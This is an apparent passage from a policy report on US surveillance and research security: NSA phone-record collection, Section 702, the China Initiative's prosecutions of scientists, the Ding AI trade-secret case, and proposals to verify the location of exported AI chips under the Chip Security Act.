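Defenders replied that counting foiled plots is the wrong test. Intelligence work is cumulative, as the board itself accepted, and a single source rarely stops an attack. The bulk database returned in moments what might take days to get by subpoena from several companies. It held five years of calls, while regulations required companies to keep theirs for only eighteen months. It also showed connections in records that an investigator would never have had grounds to request, such as regular contact between a suspect's apparently harmless friend and a second suspect.

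The defenders also valued negative results. When a plot comes to light abroad, officials need to know quickly whether anyone in the United States is involved, and a search that finds no domestic contacts lets them send their agents elsewhere. John Inglis, then the NSA's deputy director, compared the programme to an insurance policy. The board acknowledged this benefit but doubted that helping in cases that pose no threat to the country justified routinely collecting all Americans' phone records. The insurance argument is also hard to test, because a programme worth keeping and one that would never uncover a plot could both go years without finding one.

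Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the recommendation to end the programme. Both thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable, and more than a dozen judges of the secret court had approved it. Brand argued that the intrusion was small because the records had no names or content and people looked at very few of them. She added that the country might learn the programme's value only when it faced another large plot. Cook thought the majority gave too little credit to the programme's use in sorting urgent leads from false ones. Both supported tighter limits, including two hops instead of three. The majority answered that rules on use could not remove the harm of a government holding everyone's calling history, which someone might later use to harass or blackmail people. They had seen no sign of such abuse at the NSA, so they based their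 case on earlier abuses and on what the database made possible.

### The leak, the courts and the successor

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* revealed the programme, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Before then, few of the people affected could have challenged the programme, because they could not know that the agency held their records. Snowden's first document was an order to a Verizon subsidiary. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of that subsidiary, so it could now prove that the government had its records, and it sued within a week.

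That December, a trial judge in Washington concluded that the programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment. Eleven days later, a judge in New York reached the opposite conclusion and dismissed the ACLU's case. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit reversed the New York ruling, holding that Section 215 had never authorised the programme because records were not "relevant" merely because they might become useful later. The court did not decide the constitutional question or order an immediate halt, since Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was debating what to do.

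The oversight board could only advise. In early 2014, President Obama cut the number of search hops to two and required the court to approve seed numbers. But a year later, Common Dreams (2015) reported, the board still listed its first recommendation, ending the programme, as not implemented. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, and bulk collection stopped that November. The act also let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, which was similar to another of the board's proposals.

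Under the new system the phone companies kept the records. The NSA had to get the court's approval for each seed, and the companies then supplied two hops of contacts. The NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates and marketing calls, according to a 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The 2018 records involved more than 19 million phone numbers. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, calculated that this was at least 484,000 numbers per target, even counting all 40 targets from the previous year's orders. If each number had 75 contacts, two hops would reach only 5,625 numbers. Robocalls and business lines probably explain much of the gap, but it shows that an estimate based on ordinary people's contacts can greatly understate what a network search collects.

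The programme cost over $100 million in about three years, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Setzer (2020) recounts in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that the NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports using these records, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. Agents vetted someone after the first report but took no further action, and they opened a foreign intelligence investigation after the second.

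In 2018 the NSA deleted every record it had received since 2015, because companies had sent some it had no right to hold and it could not separate those from the rest. After the errors recurred, the agency suspended the programme in early 2019. Klein wrote in *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* that the NSA had decommissioned the equipment by the end of the board's review. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

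### What people stopped reading and searching for

The 2014 board predicted that bulk collection would discourage journalists' sources, campaigners and others who had lawful reasons to keep their contacts private. Snowden's disclosures let researchers look for such an effect, because millions of people learned about government surveillance in the same month.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects that might make readers nervous. The 48 articles included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). Penney used an interrupted time series, fitting one trend to the monthly figures before an event and another to those after it to detect a sudden jump or a change in direction. He found that visits fell suddenly in June 2013 and that the trend was worse afterwards. *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab,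 the Toronto research group where Penney was a fellow, reports a fall of nearly 30%, with a larger one for the topics that survey respondents rated as most sensitive.

Page counts are better evidence than asking people whether they feel watched, but the method assumes nothing else changed at the same time. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn readers to articles about terrorism, and some decline was likely once news coverage faded. Penney compared these articles with other groups of articles and dealt separately with surges of traffic caused by wars, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Page counts also can't identify who stayed away, and a supporter of surveillance would count it as a success if a few of those people were planning violence.

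He built on an earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015). They took 282 search terms, had people rate how likely each was to cause trouble with the government or embarrass the person searching, and followed the terms on Google Trends in eleven countries. After June 2013, searches for the terms rated likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by about two points on Google's 100-point index. Outside the United States, searches on embarrassing personal subjects fell as well. Google Trends shows relative popularity, not the number of searches, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some people may also have switched to a more private search engine for the same searches.

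Survey answers also suggest a chilling effect. Strategic Study India (2016) cites a 2015 Pew poll in which 87% of American adults had heard of the Snowden stories. About a third of those said they had changed their phone or internet habits as a result, and 13% said they avoided certain terms online. The two traffic studies and the poll make some effect likely, though its size and duration are much less certain. They also concern publicity about NSA surveillance in general, particularly of the internet, so nobody can tell how much of the effect was due to the phone records.

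### Section 702 and searches for Americans

The other large programme Snowden exposed is still running. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. Collecting this content is more intrusive than collecting call records, but it is done only for selected targets. *The Restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports official figures of 349,823 targets in 2025. The government needs no individual court order for any of them, because the secret court approves the general procedures once a year.

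Americans' communications enter the database when they talk to a target. The FBI can then search it for an American by name, phone number or email address without a warrant. A court opinion unsealed in May 2023 revealed that FBI staff had made more than 278,000 improper searches, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. They had looked up crime victims, people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. This happened partly because the software included Section 702 data in an agent's search unless the agent opted out.

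The FBI reversed that default and added training and approvals, and in 2024 Congress wrote the approval rules into law. Searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Supporters see these figures as proof that internal rules can work. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that critics dispute what the figures show. Fewer searches do not necessarily mean fewer improper ones, and the FBI still approves its own searches.

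The case for Section 702 is much stronger than the case for collecting phone records was. NPR quoted the government as saying that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The oversight board, which had found little value in Section 215, called Section 702 highly valuable in 2023, though its majority wanted a judge to approve searches for information about Americans. Officials object that agents often search for the victim of a foreign hack or someone a spy hopes to recruit, and could not show probable cause against a person who has done nothing wrong. A court could probably handle the current workload of about 20 searches a day, but a judge would need a standard other than probable cause for victims.

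Congress failed to agree, and Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, for the first time since its passage in 2008. Collection continued under existing court authorisations, which remain valid until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The secret court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the final date as 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate order for each target and probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

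In November 2026 senior members of both parties wanted to restore the law before the new Congress met, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing that plan, which would avoid a separate debate on warrants. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the law in the defence bill. The warrant requirement these groups want would protect only Americans, so agents could still search for foreign users of American services without a warrant.

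### An oversight board without a quorum

The board that examined all these programmes can no longer start a new review. By law its members serve six-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, leaving one Republican. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved.

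Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals were illegal, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. Walton had reprimanded the NSA over its alert list in 2009, when he sat on the secret court. On 1 July, in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three appeals judges suspended his ruling while the government appealed.

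The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) describes that decision as ending such members' protection from removal, which makes it harder for LeBlanc and Felten to win. Their case was still undecided in November 2026, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the appeals court to side with them.

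## The China Initiative and the investigation of scientists

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter spying, hacking and trade secret theft for China's benefit. Many of the people investigated were university scientists. The initiative affected far fewer people than the NSA's collection of phone records, which covered nearly everyone in the country, but the effect on each person was much greater. It is the closest modern precedent for watching AI researchers, because investigators often started with a person's foreign ties and then looked for an offence.

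The US Department of Justice had reasons to single out China. Its *Information About the Department of Justice’s China Initiative* (2020) states that about 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade secret cases had some link to China. These figures cover only the cases prosecutors chose to bring, so they partly reflect where investigators were looking. Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, named universities and research institutions among China's targets when he launched the programme.

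### From espionage to grant forms

Much of the evidence against academics came from paperwork. Scientists who apply for federal grants must list their other jobs and sources of funding. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in the United States, asked roughly 10,000 institutions to look for foreign ties that scientists had not disclosed. Officials compared grant forms with the affiliations and funders named in published papers. They also looked for members of Chinese "talent programmes", which offer money and posts in China to researchers abroad. Other leads came from tips and from border officers, who questioned scientists returning from China and searched their laptops.

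A missing affiliation is easy to find but hard to interpret. The scientist may have hidden a second salary or left out an honorary title that seemed too minor to list. The forms were also vague about which affiliations had to be listed. Prosecutors nonetheless treated some omissions as wire fraud, on the theory that a scientist who hid a Chinese post had obtained the grant by deception, even if the scientist then did all the research.

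By 2020 about half of the new cases concerned "research integrity", according to a database that *MIT Technology Review* published in December 2021. Andrew Lelling, a former federal prosecutor in Boston, had helped lead the Initiative and had charged two prominent professors. He wrote that month that it had drifted and lost some of its focus, and he wanted the Justice Department to shut down parts of it.

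### Counting the cases

The US Department of Justice never defined a China Initiative case or gave an official total. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists, counted 71 prosecutions on the department's web page in June 2021. After an update that November, the page highlighted 21, according to *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Dechert. The update removed 39 defendants, including some whose cases had collapsed, two days after *MIT Technology Review* asked the department for comment. In answers it later released, the department described the page as a fact sheet on current prosecutions and decided cases with a link to China. That could explain why it dropped dismissed cases, but the new list made the programme look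 more successful than it was.

Using court records and the department's lists, the magazine found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets, and 23 concerned research integrity. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Many cases were still open, and some defendants were hackers in China whom no American court was likely to try, so the rest were not necessarily innocent. The research cases are a better test of the charges, because most of those defendants lived in the United States and could answer them. Prosecutors dropped or judges dismissed many of these cases.

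The Justice Department's annual review, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, counted more than ten trade secret cases in total over the Initiative's first two years, and five economic espionage cases. The five include only thefts meant to benefit the Chinese government, which are harder to prove than thefts for a private company.

Of the 148 people the magazine identified, 130, or 88%, were of Chinese heritage. The department denied choosing people by ethnicity, and its defenders noted that China's recruiters often approach people with family or professional ties to China. A programme about China would therefore reach many Chinese scientists even if every agent were impartial. But the figure would worry anyone who expected mainly spies, because so many of the cases had nothing to do with spying. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the ACLU, blamed disproportionate scrutiny and novel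 legal theories, citing the prosecutions of five scientists of Asian heritage. The Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, accepted that Chinese espionage was a legitimate concern but told Congress that the department's method was ruining innocent lives.

### Anming Hu and Gang Chen

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, came under suspicion in 2018 after an FBI agent searched for him online and found signs of ties to a Chinese talent programme. Agents watched Hu and his son, a student, for nearly two years and found no evidence of spying. In 2020 prosecutors charged Hu with hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which by law may not fund joint work with China. The university dismissed him. His first trial ended in a hung jury in June 2021, and that September the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence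 that he had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The University of Tennessee later gave him his job back.

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer and naturalised American citizen, had taught at MIT since 2001. Border officers took his devices when he returned from China in January 2020, and agents arrested him a year later. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy and failing to report a foreign bank account. They also publicised millions of dollars in funding from a Chinese university, but MIT's president said the money had gone to the institute, not to Chen personally. His arrest caused outrage at MIT, as The Wire China reported, and MIT paid for his lawyers. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 after energy officials told them that the forms had not required him to disclose the affiliations.

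Both men were cleared, but only after the investigations had taken years of their working lives. An official who knew the grant rules could have found the central weakness in the case against Chen before his arrest.

Some research cases led to convictions at trial. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese heritage, of lying about his role in a talent programme and hiding income from it. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2022, but the trial judge threw out the fraud counts and an appeals court reversed the remaining conviction in 2024.

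*Science* reported in 2023 that NIH had raised concerns with universities about 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. Few of the 246 faced criminal charges. Some had broken disclosure rules seriously enough for a university to dismiss them. But universities depend on NIH money, which gave them a strong incentive to act on its suspicions, and scientists who resigned quietly had no public hearing. According to *Pandora's Box*, a journal commentary, NIH's director later acknowledged that government actions had left Asian American researchers feeling "targeted and alienated".

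### What scientists did in response

The most detailed evidence of a chilling effect comes from Xie, Lin and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent answered an online survey about how safe they felt, whether they feared doing research, and what they planned to do about grants and their careers. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the paper, gives the main results:

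| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Feared conducting research | 42% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wished to avoid federal grants (among those who held them) | 45% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

Among the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. The fear was reasonable, since many prosecutions were based on such mistakes. Some scientists were therefore giving up public money to avoid the disclosure rules, which would leave the government knowing less about their work.

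The percentages are probably too high for Chinese American scientists as a whole. The preprint *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) explains that the survey used a convenience sample of people the organisers could reach, and that the response rate is unknown. People with a grievance had more reason to take part. The 72% also includes 21% who were unsure whether they felt safe, so only about half said they felt unsafe. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which ran the survey, campaigned against the Initiative, and two of the paper's authors chaired one of its committees, according to the Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). Respondents also had reasons for fear besides the Initiative, as 65% of those asked why they felt unsafe cited anti-Asian violence, nearly as many as the 67% who cited government investigations.

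Xie and colleagues used a database of published papers to follow researchers with Chinese surnames who began publishing in the United States and later gave an address abroad. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and Stanford SCCEI puts the increase after the Initiative began at 75%. In 2010, 48% of those leaving went to mainland China or Hong Kong, and by 2021 the share going to China was 67%. But departures had been rising before the Initiative began in 2018. Chinese universities were offering better salaries and laboratories, and the pandemic disrupted careers and visas from 2020. The Initiative probably caused part of the increase, but the figures do not show how much.

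Later research also found effects on students who never came to the United States and on scientists who stayed. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2016 and 2019 Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme, and those who did enrol became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024) found that life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less, and with less impact, after the NIH investigations began. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had harmed their research, and many were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

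The evidence on more recent departures is thinner. CNN counted at least 85 scientists who left American institutions for full-time posts in China between the start of 2024 and September 2025. A news organisation's tally mostly includes well-known people, and by then cuts to American research budgets gave scientists another reason to leave. Lieber himself took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

### The case for investigating

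The Initiative did catch spies. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet engine designs by inviting an American company's engineer to lecture in China. ITIF, a think tank that favours stronger action, argues in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) that China combines hacking, theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. On this view, a government that waits for proof of theft will usually act too late, because a company cannot recover a secret once a competitor has it.

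The most important case for AI began after the Initiative ended. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models and applied for a government-sponsored talent programme himself.

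A San Francisco jury took three hours in January 2026 to convict former Google engineer Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions for lack of that proof, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes a passage in which the judge wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal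 After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

Ding has appealed. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, MLex reported. The sanctions covered five entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Officials can impose sanctions without proving anything to a jury.

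The Ding case supports vigilance about AI secrets, but it does little to support scrutiny based on national origin. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google itself detected the copying and reported it. A company can monitor who copies its confidential files without considering where its employees were born. But Ding had been copying files for a year before Google detected it, and a more capable thief might have passed them on in that time.

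### What the rules ask of AI researchers

The Initiative relied on prosecutions, while the research-security rules that followed rely mainly on disclosure and training. A January 2021 presidential memorandum told funding agencies to standardise what scientists must disclose. It also required institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run research-security programmes covering cybersecurity, foreign travel and export controls. A 2022 law bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects. Since October 2025, the National Science Foundation has required senior researchers applying for grants to certify that they have taken research-security training within the past year. Clearer forms make honest mistakes less likely, although a false certification is also easier to prosecute. Most of these rules do not apply to AI companies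 that take no federal research money.

Export controls apply to both companies and universities. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An American chip company may need a licence before showing certain designs to a Chinese engineer in its California office, unless the engineer is a permanent resident. Employers sponsoring skilled foreign workers for H-1B visas must certify whether they will need such a licence.

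The rule exempts published information and "fundamental research", meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A university laboratory working on open AI research can usually admit students of any nationality, but it may lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor block publication for security reasons. Unpublished work at an AI company is not exempt, although most knowledge about building models is not on the list of tightly controlled technologies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a separate rule to control exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce that rule.

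Deemed export rules treat colleagues differently because of their citizenship, and cautious employers may go further than the law requires. The Justice Department has penalised some employers for this. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department found that its export compliance checks discriminated against non-citizens who were entitled to work.

### Attempts to bring it back

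The Justice Department closed the Initiative on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that the programme had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He promised closer review of academic cases and more use of civil penalties. The department replaced the Initiative with a broader strategy against hostile states, including Russia and Iran.

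Some members of Congress wanted the Initiative restored. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report told the Justice Department to restore it, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. The report called for an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence against businesses, research institutions and academia, in text that Chu and Hirono quoted in a letter opposing it. Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chairman, defended the instruction as necessary to counter Chinese technology theft. Congress removed the instruction before passing the bill in January 2026, as the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) announced, and the Initiative has not formally returned. The department can still bring the same kinds of cases without Congress's permission,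 and a later attorney general could change the limits Olsen announced in 2022, which were internal policy.

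## Tracking AI chips after they are sold

Unlike the China Initiative, in which investigators looked for suspicious facts about people, American controls on AI hardware start with the chips, which often cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, to stop their armed forces and companies from using them to build powerful models. Monitoring chips intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring phone calls, but a log of where a chip is and when it runs can also reveal what its owner does.

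### How officials find smuggled chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants export licences and enforces the rules. A company that wants to sell controlled chips to a restricted country must tell the bureau who is buying them and how many. These files are normally confidential. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export law to publish some of them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Officials had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million sought, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It was unclear how many had arrived. Publication let voters judge the government's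 decisions, but it also exposed the orders of named customers.

A licence file records what a buyer promised. To learn what happened afterwards, BIS uses trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own admissions and visits to buyers overseas, known as end-use checks. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, described these methods to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* He said that smuggling is easier because most of the chips are made outside the United States, beyond the easy reach of American police, and because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom could divert it.

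A case from August 2025 shows how investigators combine these sources. Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people who ran a small California company, ALX Solutions, with sending Nvidia chips to China without licences. Export records showed about twenty shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from Hong Kong and mainland China. An American export officer in Singapore could not confirm that one large order had arrived. Agents took the most intrusive step last, searching the office and seizing phones once the paperwork had given them reason to suspect particular people. Prosecutors said the phones contained messages about routing chips through Malaysia.

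Officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert, as Reuters revealed that month. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, took the tracking as a sign that even President Trump recognised the failures of export controls. On civil liberties grounds, tracking individual suspicious shipments is much easier to defend than putting a tracker in every chip.

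Inspections can fail to detect smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Prosecutors alleged that the group had set out dummy servers for inspectors to count.

Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. One estimate suggests that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which Tavenner equates to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much of the trade remains hidden. If half is hidden, the true total would be twice what investigators have found, and if 90% is hidden, it would be ten times as much.

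Few people dispute that AI chips are being smuggled into China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced type at the time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country.

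### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

Location verification means any method of checking that an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be. Satellite positioning works badly for this. The signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, and they are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message:

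1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and records how long the exchange took.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

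If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, and the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is usually much closer, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delays. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look further away, but can make it look nearer only by finding a faster route. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would set the limit at 1,500 km.

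Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore checks by timing a chip's reply. Shenzhen, in China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply through fibre from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply in 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km of Singapore and rules out Shenzhen. A reply in 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested network. A fast reply can therefore clear an honest owner, but a slow one does not prove that the chip is somewhere else.

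Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that, according to CSET, location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but it may not be enough near a border.

### Which methods work

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed five kinds of check: visits by inspectors, chips mailed in for inspection, inspections over video, software that keeps an inventory, and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite positioning, estimating a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and the timed signal, which they call ping-based location verification. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and timed signals met all four criteria. The others all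 fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

They then simulated more than ten million scenarios, estimating what visits and timed signals would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In these simulations, visits never caught more chips per dollar than signals did. The ranking is therefore hard to dispute on cost, unless smugglers learn to defeat the signal in ways the model did not include. The researchers still want visits as a follow-up, because a failed check shows only that a chip may have left its approved place, and someone has to go there to find out whether it has.

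Overall, they expected timed signals to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But they thought the method's serious shortcomings had received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added expense would deter.

A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could put it on a machine in Malaysia that answered the server promptly while the chip was used in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and in small tests their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy. A smuggler can also keep a chip off the internet. The server would detect that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it had gone. Location checks also won't catch a Chinese company that rents chips in a foreign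 data centre, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

A chip's failure to respond is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a flagged conversation with an AI model, because smuggling is common. In a hypothetical case, a million chips are exported, 5% are smuggled and stop responding, and 2% of the rest fail to respond because of faults. The server would flag 50,000 smuggled chips and 19,000 legitimate ones, so nearly three in four flags would be right. If only one chip in a thousand were smuggled, about 19 in 20 flags would be wrong.

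### The Chip Security Act

Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips. A July redraft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed regular audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that it still controlled its chips, timed signals, or other methods that the commerce secretary approved. An August version for the annual defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to one year. Congress passed that defence bill without the chip provisions.

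The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require each covered chip sent to or transferred within a foreign country to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be physical, such as an audit, and would only need to use techniques feasible when the law takes effect.

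After consulting the public, the secretary must also write a rule requiring reports to BIS when there is evidence of tampering or a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden hands. The rule must allow reasonable time to check or repair a faulty mechanism. The August 2025 text required companies with permission to export to give notification, but the reporting clause that Rehman quotes leaves open who would report. CSET recommends giving the job to a single body that knows each chip's intended location, because a chip may change hands several times.

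This wording matters for due process because a company would have to report that it could not rule out smuggling, which is a much lower standard than having evidence of it. That may be acceptable if the only consequence is a phone call or a visit. Refusing a buyer's next licence because of an unexplained lack of response would be much harder for BIS to justify.

Rehman, who wants a stricter law, objects to the word "periodic" in the audit clause because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move hardware beforehand. The alleged dummy servers lend some support to this objection. Rehman also notes that the bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues for making this record mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

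In July 2026 Senate leaders planned to add the act and two other chip bills to the next defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that by November Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, saw growing agreement on limiting chip exports to China. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last one needed to include them, Faisal reported, and negotiators expected to release the final text within days. On 4 December the act was close to passage, but its details could still change.

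### What a location signal reveals

A reply to a timed signal reveals which chip answered, that it was switched on and connected, and roughly how far away it could have been, but not the data it is processing. Repeated replies create a record of this information over time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* points out that tracking can show when someone is using a chip as well as where.

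Tracking the chips in a large data centre exposes little private information. The operator is a company, its building is hard to hide, and its suppliers already know what it bought. But a competitor could use a daily count of working chips to see how fast the company was expanding, and a foreign military could use it to choose targets. The records would need careful protection even though they contain nothing personal.

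A university's chips usually sit in a shared cluster, and the signal identifies the machine, not the person running a program on it. The risk comes when a laboratory lends a server to a partner abroad or leaves it unplugged during building work. Scientists who remember prosecutions over grant forms may worry that an innocent gap in the record will lead to questions about whoever signed for the machine, particularly if that person was born in China.

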